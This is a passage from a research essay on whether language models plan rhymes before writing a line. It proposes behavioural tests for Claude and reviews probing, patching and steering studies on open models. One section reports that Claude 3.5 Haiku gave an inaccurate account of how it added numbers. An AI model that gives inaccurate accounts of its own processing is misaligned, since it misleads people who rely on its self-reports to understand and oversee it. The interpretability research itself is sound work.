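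An instruction such as "Begin the second line with 'His hunger was a powerful'" has the same flaw in every reply. The prompt already contains the opening, so the model can plan for "habit" before it reaches the line break. Such an instruction may be an interesting test of how a model handles a constraint, but it doesn't replace prefill.

The experimenter can measure how much the substitute changes the results by running both versions on a model that accepts prefill. Haiku 4.5 is one option, but Opus 4.5, while it remains available, is a better guide to Opus 4.6. A simple measure of disagreement is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' rates for each ending. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that prefill gives "habit" 60% of the time, "rabbit" 10% and other words 30%, while the request gives 45%, 15% and 40%. The disagreement is (15 + 5 + 10)/2, or 15 percentage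 points. Two batches of 200 prefilled lines would differ by about 5 points on average by chance, so most of this disagreement would probably be real.

The substitute could still be useful if it preserved the difference between the rhymed lines and the control. In the worked example, the model added a word after "an" 26 percentage points more often when it had to rhyme. If the request produced a difference of about that size on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, researchers could reasonably try it on newer models. If the difference shrank to 5 points, finding no effect on Opus 4.6 would not show whether that model plans.

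## Changing or removing the rhyme requirement

The experimenter can avoid the problems with prefill by changing only the first line and letting the model write all of the second. This test works on any Claude model that can answer without written reasoning, including Opus 4.6.

### Swapping the sound and keeping the sense

Consider two first lines that differ in one word:

> He woke that morning with a dreadful pain,

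> He woke that morning with a dreadful ache,

"Pain" and "ache" mean nearly the same thing, but a first line ending in "pain" needs a rhyme like "rain" or "again", while one ending in "ache" needs a rhyme like "wake" or "mistake". An improvising model should open its second line in the same ways after either. A planning model might more often write "He blamed the damp" after "pain", leading to "rain", and "He cursed the bed" after "ache", leading to "awake".

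The user's message is "Write the second line of this rhyming couplet. Reply with that line only", followed by a first line ending in either "pain" or "ache". The experimenter collects 50 replies to each version and cuts every reply after its first word, then after its second, and so on. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, then predicts from each fragment which word ended the first line. If the fragments contain no clue, it will be right about half the time.

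The best accuracy any classifier could reach is 1/2 + D/2, where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of rates. In the earlier invented example, a planning model wrote "like" 66% of the time for one sound and 26% for another, so D is 0.40 and the best possible accuracy is 70%. Real classifiers do worse, especially when trained on only a hundred short lines, so a measured accuracy gives a lower bound on how much the openings differ. Researchers can get around the shortage of lines by showing another company's language model both first lines and the fragment, and having it guess which first line the fragment followed. That model needs no further training, and it can already predict that "rain" often follows "pouring". A classifier trained on the lines has to be scored on lines left out of its training.

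### Two controls for meaning and echo

An ache is duller than a pain and lasts longer, and a classifier could pick up on that difference in meaning. The control is a set of near-synonyms that rhyme with each other, such as "moan" and "groan", "gloom" and "doom", or "crash" and "smash". Swapping them changes the meaning a little but keeps the required rhyme the same, so the classifier's accuracy on these pairs shows how well it can do from a small change of meaning alone. People should first rate how close in meaning all the pairs are, because the control fails if its pairs are closer than the pairs that change the rhyme.

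Jacopin used a control of this kind in an experiment on the internals of the small open model Gemma 2 2B. His main pairs of poems were identical up to the last word of the third line, where the rhyme changed. In the control pairs, the two last words rhymed with each other. Transferring internal activity between the control poems changed the number of rhyming lines from 136 to 114 out of 420, a difference that chance could explain.

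Echo is harder to exclude. After "ache", a model might put "wake" or "break" early in the line because it has just read a similar sound, with no effect on how the line ends. Maar and colleagues saw a model sometimes produce a suitable rhyming word before the line would naturally have ended. The experimenter can check for echo by repeating the "pain" and "ache" prompts with a request for an unrhymed second line. Any echo should remain, because it doesn't depend on having a rhyme to prepare. If the model instead steers away from rhyming words, its openings will differ more between the "pain" and "ache" prompts, which would raise the accuracy in the control and make the test more conservative.

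This check works only if the model follows the instruction not to rhyme. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found that ChatGPT wrote rhymed verse even when he wanted unrhymed dactylic hexameter, the metre of Longfellow's "Evangeline". Newer models may follow the instruction better, but the experimenter should still count the rhymes in every unrhymed condition, including the controls for the resampling and prefill tests. If a third of the lines in a control rhyme, the effect will look smaller than it is.

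### A worked example

The table gives invented accuracies for second lines of seven words, averaged over 60 pairs with different sounds and 30 control pairs that rhyme.

| Words the classifier sees | Different sounds ("pain", "ache") | Same sound ("moan", "groan") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 51% | 1 point |
| 2 | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| 3 | 59% | 54% | 5 points |
| 4 | 66% | 55% | 11 points |
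| 5 | 71% | 56% | 15 points |
| 6 | 77% | 56% | 21 points |
| 7 (whole line) | 97% | 57% | 40 points |

The last row provides no evidence of planning, because the rhyme word itself reveals the required sound and any model that rhymes would show a gap there. An improvising model would show a gap only in that row, but here the gap opens earlier. If accuracy varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on each difference would be about 5 points, so the gap at the third word is borderline and the gap at the fourth is clear. This model would be using the required sound at least three words before the rhyme.

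Accuracy after four words is a sensible choice for the one result to preregister. The point where a line stops complicates accuracy measured after later words, and it also affects the regeneration test.

### Regenerating the last word without the first line

A classifier can show that the openings differ, but not that they differ in a useful way. For that, the words after "pain" have to make an "-ain" ending easier to reach. The regeneration test measures this. Maar and colleagues ran it on open models as follows:

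1. Give the model a first line from a known rhyme family, under the heading "A rhyming couplet:", and sample 50 second lines. They did this for 20 first lines in each of ten families, which made 1,000 couplets per family.
2. Keep only the second line, so that nothing shows it came from a rhyming poem.
3. Delete its last word.
4. Have the same model supply a new last word.
5. Count how often the new word belongs to the original family, and compare that with how often words from the other families turn up.

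Without any steering, the original rhyme family returned more often than chance in all 23 models tested. The models ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a Claude model. This is the broadest published evidence that language models write lines that lead to their rhymes, and anyone can collect such evidence from text alone.

Removing the first line is essential, because a model that has "pain" in its context can find a rhyme for it at the end of almost any line. In a related test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, and their Qwen-3 models produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even from lines written under steering towards another sound.

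To test this on Claude, an experimenter can open a new conversation and give it the line with a blank at the end, after this request: "Fill the gap with one word. Reply with that word only." The request shouldn't mention poems or rhyme. The test doesn't need prefill. Repeating it with another company's model would show whether a different model can also detect how the line prepares for its last word, or only one with Claude's habits.

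The lines from the sound-swap test make better material than ordinary couplets because they come in pairs on the same topic. Suppose the gap-filling gives these invented results:

| Source of the line | Filled with an "-ain" word | Filled with an "-ake" word |
|---|---|---|
| Written after "pain" | 24% | 5% |
| Written after "ache" | 10% | 16% |

Lines written after "ache" had no reason to prepare for "-ain", yet 10% of them received an "-ain" word, because "rain" and "again" are common and suit a gloomy subject. Subtracting this 10% from the 24% leaves 14 points for preparation, and the equivalent figure for "-ake" is 11. Comparing the 24% with the average for unrelated rhyme families, which might be 3%, would have counted the topic's effect as planning.

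Keeping only the lines that rhymed could make an improvising model look like a planning one. An improvising model succeeds more often when the middle of its line happens to suit a rhyme, so its successful lines will look planned. Maar and colleagues avoided this mistake by using every line, and a test on Claude should too.

The second is that a model could write without any plan until a rhyming word happens to fit, and then end the line there. The words before the gap would suit the rhyme because of where the line stopped. This could account for some of the above-chance results in open models. To rule it out, the experimenter can cut every line after its fourth word and have the model finish it without seeing the first line. The choice of where to stop can't have influenced four words that came well before it. With more words to add, the model will return to the original rhyme family less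 often, so this version needs more samples.

### Early and late notice of the rhyme

The notice test, a proposal like the sound swap, would measure how much a model gains from knowing the required sound before it writes. It uses two messages. The first reads: "Write a line of verse about a man who finds a carrot. Write seven words, then a dash in place of the last word. The missing word will have to rhyme with a word I choose." The second asks for the missing word. With early notice, the first message ends by naming the chosen word, "train". With late notice, the second message begins by naming it.

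Either way, the model has read the same instructions by the time it writes the last word. A model that improvises gains nothing from being told the sound early, because it doesn't use the sound until the end, whereas a model that plans can write towards "rain" from the start. The fixed number of words keeps the model from stopping wherever a rhyme happens to fit. The chosen words should be unrelated to the subject, so that their meaning seldom helps.

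Suppose the experimenter does this with 400 subjects, all results again being invented:

| Outcome | Early notice | Late notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymes and makes sense | 86% | 58% |
| Rhymes but makes no sense | 8% | 27% |
| Makes sense but does not rhyme | 5% | 12% |
| Neither | 1% | 3% |

Telling the model the rhyme sound early raises the share of good lines by 28 points, give or take 6. Counting rhymes alone would have shown a much smaller gain, from 85% to 94%, because a model that learns the sound late can still rhyme by writing a line that doesn't make sense. Whoever judges whether the lines make sense must not know which ones were written with early notice.

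The measured gain is probably too small, because a model that expects an unknown rhyme may leave itself an easy ending, such as "and then he saw the", which many nouns can complete. This prepares it for any rhyme sound, and helps only the lines with late notice. But the instructions also draw far more attention to the rhyme than a request for a couplet does. A large gain would show that the model can prepare when told to, and we would still need the sound-swap test to show that it does so in an ordinary poem.

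### Common sounds, rare sounds and prescribed words

An improviser's success should depend heavily on how many rhymes are available. Suppose each word in a rhyme family has a 5% chance of fitting the end of a given line, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of K words fits is then 1 − 0.95^K, which is 87% for 40 words but 23% for five. A planner can pick one of the five first and write the line around it, so its success should fall much less.

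The 5% is invented, but the experimenter can estimate the real figure by taking lines written for other sounds and having people judge which words from the family could end them. If five-word families fit a quarter of those lines and Claude still writes sensible rhymes for such families 90% of the time, improvisation is a poor explanation. The main rival explanation is stock phrases. "Love" has few rhymes, but a model could succeed there by reciting a familiar pairing, such as "love" with "the stars above".

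Small rhyme families also suit the sound-swap test. When twenty endings are possible, the model may prepare a little for each, which would make the openings hard to tell apart. With three or four possible endings, the openings should be easier to distinguish. Finding no difference between two very large families is therefore weaker evidence against planning than finding none between two small ones.

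Words with almost no rhymes, such as "month", are less useful for detecting a plan because Claude has few rhymes to plan for, but they are useful for checking the scoring. If the program counts 15% of second lines as rhyming with "month", it is accepting near rhymes.

An alternating scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, has a built-in control. When "pain" is swapped for "ache" at the end of the first line, the second line doesn't have to rhyme with either word, so any change in its opening words comes from meaning or echo. To test the third line, which does have to rhyme with the first, the experimenter supplies the first two lines, keeps the second identical in both versions, and samples the third. If the opening of the third line changes more than the opening of the second did, the model is preparing to rhyme with a word from two lines earlier.

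However, models may not keep to the scheme. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026), language models marked the rhymes in existing poems and sometimes treated a ballad stanza, where only the second and fourth lines rhyme, as two couplets. A model that makes the same mistake when writing will rhyme its second line with its first and spoil the control.

Prescribing the last word, with an instruction such as "End the line with the word 'rain'", gives an upper limit on preparation because the model no longer has to choose the word. The prescribed words should come from the model's own earlier endings, in the same proportions, so that the prescribed and free lines have the same mix of target words. For example, a classifier might then tell "-ain" lines from "-ake" lines after four words with 82% accuracy, compared with 66% in the free lines and 55% in the rhyming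 control. The free lines would then show 11 of a possible 27 percentage points above the control, or about 40% of the preparation the model is capable of.

A first line that strongly hints at one word is a poor substitute for prescribing it. Maar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 ending in "light", whose first lines were meant to suggest the final word, and then had open models write 500 second lines for each. Only a few of the first lines led to the intended word at least 80% of the time.

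### Asking the model for its last word

An experimenter can show Claude a first line and ask, "You are going to write the second line of this rhyming couplet. Which word will it end with?" The question has to go in a separate conversation from the poem, because if the model answers "rabbit" and then writes the line, "rabbit" is already in the text it is continuing and it will probably end the line with that word.

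Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own tendencies would often name the wrong word, because the ending isn't fixed before the line begins. For the unsteered carrot lines that Lindsey and colleagues sampled, always answering "habit" would be right in 34% of cases. Drawing the answer from the true distribution would be right in about 28% (0.34² + 0.34² + 0.22², for "habit", "it" and "rabbit"). The experimenter should therefore collect many answers and compare their distribution with that of the actual endings, rather than count individual matches.

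Close agreement would still be weak evidence of planning. A model asked for the last word can work one out on the spot, whether or not it does anything similar when it writes. Many readers would also guess "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 but was wrong about how it had done so. One process estimated the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out that it must end in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition through different processes, with its explanations imitating those in its training data. That data also contains plenty of advice on choosing a rhyme before writing the line, so if Claude says that it picked "rabbit" first, it may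 be repeating that advice.

Anyone can check a model's prediction of a word, unlike its explanation of its method. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had ten models predict the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in their own upcoming reply, without written reasoning. The models were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Across all the tasks in the study, they generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The study included no Claude models, and the replies were not verse.

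Other results point the opposite way. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, and the predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the other models' behaviour from the same records, the correlation was 0.28. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study closer to rhyme, by Song and colleagues, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

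The experiment therefore needs a second model as a control. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses this control to test whether models can report their own temperature. Other models guess the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and a self-report counts only if it is more accurate than their guesses. For couplets, another company's model would see the first line and predict how Claude's second line will end. If it does as well as Claude, the answers come from general knowledge of rhyme. If Claude does better, it has some information about its own output, but that doesn't show how it writes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can report their internal states, also distinguishes a model that predicts itself well from one that is aware of its own processing. Neither result would provide evidence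 about the words in the middle of the line, where the evidence for backward planning has to be.

### How well current models rhyme

All of these tests depend on how often the model normally rhymes, and there seems to be no published rate for a current Claude model writing English couplets. The carrot couplet gives a hint for an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ended 56% of its free lines in "habit" or "rabbit".

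Other models' rhyming skill varies widely with the task. The small base models in Jacopin's study, which have had no training as assistants, never rhymed when given a bare prompt, but rhymed in up to 78% of cases when other rhyming lines came first. When he forced rhyme words other than the usual ones, the rate fell to between 1% and 26%. The rhyme scheme also mattered. On poems made of successive couplets, Gemma 2 2B rhymed in 20% to 42% of lines and Llama 3.2 1B in at most 8%. Maar and colleagues found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions rhyme more consistently.

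Stronger models still struggle with harder forms. Klumpp, in *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry* (2026), compared German translations of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and found that language models lagged behind professional translators, most of all in keeping the rhyme scheme. The wording of the prompt made a significant difference. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), models wrote modern Greek poems to exact specifications, such as four lines with a certain type of rhyme. When no program checked their drafts, at most one poem in 26 met its specification.

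Recognising rhymes is a separate skill from writing them. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Claude did better than the other language models in four of seven languages, but no language model matched a specialised program in any of them. Claude may therefore write good rhymes and still judge them badly, which is one more reason to score the lines with a dictionary.

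The experimenter should first run a pilot of a few hundred couplets with the intended model and prompt. Very high and very low rates affect the tests differently.

| Test | If the model nearly always rhymes | If it seldom rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound swap | Works well, since it measures the opening words | The effect shrinks with the share of lines written towards a rhyme |
| Regeneration | Works well, unless the last words are obvious in any case | The original family returns at close to the chance rate |
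| Early and late notice | Shows no gain if late notice also succeeds nearly every time | Shows no gain because both conditions fail |
| Predicting the last word | A few common rhymes can produce agreement by themselves | The endings are too scattered to predict |

If a model succeeds even with late notice, using rare sounds solves the problem by making the last word harder to find. A low rhyme rate is a bigger problem. If a model writes towards a rhyme in only a fifth of its lines, a 40-point shift in how often it writes "like" shrinks to 8 points, close to the smallest effect that 60 pairs can detect. Discarding the lines that don't rhyme would bring back the selection problem from the regeneration test. Jacopin left Llama out of one experiment because its rhyme rate was below the 15% he needed to detect a change. A test on Claude should also set a minimum rhyme rate, probably a much higher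 one, and treat a null result below it as uninformative.

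## What has been found inside open models

Tests on Claude's text can show that the early words of a line depend on the required rhyme, but not which part of the model is responsible. In an open model, researchers can change the activity at a single token and see whether the rhyme changes. Five studies have looked inside open models writing couplets or short poems. None found the full pattern that Lindsey and colleagues reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their results differ on how much of it open models have. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

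| Study | Models | Does changing the newline change the rhyme? | Does the line lead up to the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues, August 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | No sign of a plan at any token, in one poem | No |
| Maar and colleagues, January 2026 | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Strongly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, in all 23 |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, April 2026 | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Not tested separately | Hardly |
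| Ma and Rui, May 2026 | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Only in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin, September 2026 | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | No | Not tested |

### Readable information and used information

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of a model's second line, then tested them on 200 more. That word comes about eight tokens after the newline. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a program that used only word frequencies, but on couplets they did far better.

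In the largest model of each family, the probe at the newline did clearly better than the probe at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. For Gemma 3, the newline probe's lead grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 points at 27B. For Qwen3 and Llama 3 models up to 8B, the lead was too small to distinguish from zero.

A successful probe shows that a researcher can decode the rhyme from the model's activations at the newline, but not that the model uses this information. The newline comes right after the word to be rhymed, so attention may copy the sound of that word there without any later step using the copy.

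Hanna and Ameisen demonstrate the difference with a test in which models were given the opening sentence of a story and asked for a second one that introduced a new animal. In some of the models, a probe at the last token of the prompt was fairly good at predicting which of four animals would appear. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the token had held a plan, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared less than 10% of the time, and over 70% of the sentences kept their original animal. The wording before the animal wasn't specific to it either. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

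### Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line

Activation patching replaces a model's activity at one token and can test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. For each pair of synonyms, such as "fright" and "fear", Ma and Rui patched activity between the two words' first lines and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other word. The table gives results for nine of their 14 models, and each figure is based on 100 lines.

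| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. However, patching the activations at that position almost never changed the rhyme, except in Gemma 3 27B.

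The high figures for the last word are weak evidence of planning. A model that improvises still uses the first line to choose a rhyme, so if researchers have replaced "fright" with "fear" there, it will rhyme with "fear" even though it planned nothing. Figures for the newline are stronger evidence because the newline contains no word to rhyme with, so any rhyme information there must have come from an earlier token.

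Gemma 3 27B processes every token through 62 layers, and researchers can patch one layer at a time. Patching the last word worked well in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which the model copies the rhyme information to the newline and the copy then matters more than the original.

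In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in every layer, including late ones. By the late layers, the old rhyme could already have been copied to the newline, but the models still rhymed with the patched word. They evidently keep attending to the last word itself.

Ma and Rui traced the handoff to attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each carry information between tokens. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the newline to the last word, then patched the highest-ranked ones together. Patching one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

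A stricter test isolated the route from the last word through those five heads to the newline. The researchers changed only the last word, recorded what the heads then passed to the newline, and inserted the recordings into an otherwise normal run. The model then produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which was about 90% of the effect of patching the newline's best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect. The test used only five pairs of first lines, so the 90% figure is rough, and other rhymes may use other heads.

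Maar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about position by steering. They averaged a model's activity over 85 first lines from each of two rhyme families and took the difference between the averages. They then multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activity at a single token. For each of 20 pairs of families, they sampled 1,000 couplets and counted those that ended with a word from the new family.

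Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. In nearly all of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. At the newline, the effect was strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it was slightly weaker than at the last word. When Ma and Rui used steering as a cross-check, it reached 85% to 95% at the newline in Gemma 3 27B and had no effect there in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Two teams using two methods therefore reached the same conclusion about Gemma 3 27B.

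Differences in how the model families split text into tokens might explain their different results, but the examples that Maar and colleagues print are evidence against this. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma 3 treats them as separate tokens. The printed first lines have no final comma, yet newline steering still had little effect in Qwen3 and Llama.

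### How Gemma uses the newline

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". It also tends to be active at the newline after a first line that ends in such a word, but not at the newline after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not at the newline. In another test, the team steered Gemma 2 9B at the newline with the difference between the "night" feature and one for words like "deep", and the new rhyme appeared in 832 of 1,000 lines.

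The team then looked for the heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. They chose points where steering changed the model's preferred next word. For example, after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model normally wrote that the house stood for years "enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain" at the newline, it preferred "enduring sun and rain".

At that point the researchers removed the steering but gave two attention heads the activity they had with steering on. This recovered 89% of the shift from "every" to "sun". In three other couplets it recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. In the 66% couplet, the original word was still slightly more likely, so recovering most of the shift wasn't enough to change the line. Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they usually affect the choice of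 word only towards the end of the second line.

The attention heads Ma and Rui identified in Gemma 3 27B copy the rhyme to the newline, and the heads in Gemma 2 9B read it from the newline and from the last word. Together these two steps would make a complete route, but nobody has traced both in one model.

Ma and Rui also acknowledge that, in patching and steering experiments, information inserted at the newline might affect the rhyme even if the model normally ignores what is there. Maar and colleagues have some evidence that Gemma 3 27B normally benefits from the newline but can manage without it. They blocked later tokens from attending to the last word of the first line, the newline, or both. With both blocked, the model rhymed badly. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well and prepared well for the rhyme, but it prepared best with both available.

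This second route also limits what a failed patch can show. If a model reads the rhyme from two places and researchers change only one, the other still carries the old rhyme. The results for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B show that the newline can't override the last word in those models, but the models might still use both.

### Small models

Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B the first three lines of a poem and stopped at the newline, so each model had to write the whole fourth line. At that newline, he suppressed features for the expected rhyme, injected a feature for another word, or did both. He collected 8,640 lines over 36 runs, including the unsteered lines.

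On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and never did so without steering. The rhyme stayed at the end of the line. A typical example, "Around the beach he soon found out", rhymes with "about" in the previous line.

On Jacopin's preregistered measure, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme family rose from 21 out of 720 without steering to 38 with it. Some of these lines just repeated "around". When he excluded lines where the word had already appeared before the end, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it. He chose this recount after seeing the data, but even the preregistered result was far below the 70% success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude.

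The choice of features could explain part of the failure. Jacopin looked for features that directly promote a given word, and injecting one makes the model write the word at once. Lindsey and colleagues instead used features that were already active at the newline.

His patching test avoids this problem because it needs no features. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the rhyme word of the third line, and replaced the model's activity at the newline in one poem with that from the other. Gemma 2 2B then switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could produce. The test could have detected a switching rate of 1.4%. The activity at the newline differed slightly between the paired poems, so it carried some trace of the word before it, but the model made no detectable use of that trace when it reached the rhyme.

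This result corrects Jacopin's earlier report, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), that Claude's planning site replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In July he added a note explaining that steering had worked at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and that steering at the newline had no effect. An effect just before the rhyme is unsurprising, since the randomly chosen features he injected also usually affected the output most there, though much more weakly.

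Nainani and colleagues also found no plan in Gemma 2 2B, though they tested only the carrot couplet. When the model wrote its line ending in "a crunchy habit", no feature both pointed to a later word and influenced the words leading up to it. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. The other features that contributed to that word responded to fragments of sound, such as "et", or to compulsion, as in "had to grab".

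The method can find planning in this model. Of 60 programming tasks, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. In one planned task, the model had to sort pairs by their second item. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because a feature for "1", the index of that item, was already active. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. But the method tests for a particular future word, so it could miss a plan that specified only a sound.

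### How strong the steering was

Jacopin argues that Maar and colleagues' comparisons between models are confounded because they multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, regardless of its length. He measured lengths of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier adds far more activity in one model than in another. When he repeated the procedure on these three models, steering lowered the rhyme rate from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B.

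The objection is weaker than the difference in vector lengths makes it seem. A steering vector is the difference between a model's own activity on two rhyme families, so a multiplier of 1.5 means one and a half times that model's natural difference. If all of a model's activity is large, its vectors will be long too. To show that Gemma was steered more strongly, Jacopin would need to compare each vector with the usual size of activity in the same model.

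His repetition also differs from the original. He steered at a fixed depth, about 80% of the way through the layers, whereas Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, usually an early one for the last word. They counted lines that ended in the new rhyme family, while he reports whether rhyming became more or less frequent.

Still, ranking the 23 models by steering success would be unreliable, because a model could score badly with a multiplier of 1.5 and well with a multiplier of 3. The contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the largest Qwen3 and Llama models doesn't depend on the multiplier, since patching, which has no strength setting, shows it too.

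### Whether the line leads up to the new rhyme

Planning in the full sense requires the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen3 by swapping the middles of lines.

The researchers began with couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, such as "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those for the rhyme of another, randomly chosen couplet. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, Qwen3 14B rhymes about 60% of its couplets.

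Suppose the new sound is "-ight" and the steered line, invented here, is "Hope flickers in the coming night". Removing the last word of each line leaves two openings:

- the original opening, "Hope flickers where the shadows"
- the steered opening, "Hope flickers in the coming"

The researchers put each opening after the first line and had the model supply the last word, once with steering towards the new rhyme and once without.

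| Opening | Steering while the model adds the last word | Rhyme counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Towards the new rhyme | New | About the same as with the steered opening |
| Steered | Towards the new rhyme | New | About the same as with the original opening |
| Original | None | Original | Nearly 100% |
| Steered | None | Original | Nearly 60% |

The first two rows are the main test. The original opening, written for a different rhyme, worked as well as the steered opening for reaching an "-ight" word. If the model had written the steered opening to prepare for "-ight", that opening should have worked better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward, since the steered features determine the rhyme, but show no strong backward planning.

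The figure for the original opening was bound to be close to 100%, so the last two rows only seem to point the other way when they show the original rhyme fitting better after that opening. The researchers had selected couplets that rhymed. They also had the model take the most likely word at each step, so giving it back its own opening should produce the same last word.

The main test also has a weakness, because its rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. Steering may therefore have worked well on some couplets and failed on others. If it always succeeded on 40% of the couplets and never on the rest, changing the opening would make no difference, however well the opening prepared for the rhyme.

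Steering changed the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than random sampling alone would cause. However, the new words didn't suit the new rhyme any better. Results for these larger models leaned slightly towards preparation.

Hanna and Ameisen also traced how Qwen3 usually finds its rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the rhyme sound. When the researchers suppressed these features, most models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had previously rhymed. Amplifying the features early in the line made a rhyme appear more than two tokens sooner than usual. This process is close to improvisation, since the model retrieves the sound shortly before using it.

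Both of Jacopin's papers, which came later, say that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, but Hanna and Ameisen's own section on couplets is headed "Qwen-3 use little planning when completing couplets".

Maar and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They use the regeneration test, in which the model restores a missing last word without seeing the first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" suits "light" even without the first line. Across the 23 models, the restored word belonged to the new rhyme family for steered lines about as often as it belonged to the original family for normal lines.

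The 23 models include Qwen3 8B and 14B, so the two studies disagree about the same models. There are several possible reasons:

- **The first line.** Hanna and Ameisen left it in place, where it could hide a small amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues removed it.
- **The topic.** A vector averaged over lines ending in words like "night" and "light" may carry darkness and brightness as well as a sound. It could make a line suit "light" by changing its subject. Hanna and Ameisen's features respond to fragments of sound and should carry less meaning.
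- **The standard.** Maar and colleagues ask whether a line leads to its rhyme family more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether it does so better than a line written for another rhyme.

Two studies are compatible with models that prepare for a rhyme in the last few words before it and do little earlier. In some Qwen3 14B couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word, such as "night", active while the model was still writing "in the". They consider these features candidates for planning over a short phrase. To test them, they amplified such features in the middle of simple children's stories. In the 14B model, about 10% of the results contained the word, made sense and had changed the preceding words to suit it. The clearest changes that Maar and colleagues traced in Gemma 2 9B also came a few words before the rhyme.

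### What explains the disagreements

Model size explains many of the negative results. No study found a strong effect at the newline in a model smaller than 9B, and most measures of planning improve with size. But Gemma 2 9B responds at the newline, while the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. Both models that respond are from Google's Gemma family, and nobody has identified what in their design or training is responsible.

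Much of the conflict over whether Gemma 2 2B plans its rhymes comes from different definitions of planning. Nainani and colleagues looked for a particular word in a single poem and found no plan, while Maar and colleagues looked for a rhyme family over thousands of lines and found an effect above chance. The results can both be right if the model prepares slightly for a sound but never for a particular word.

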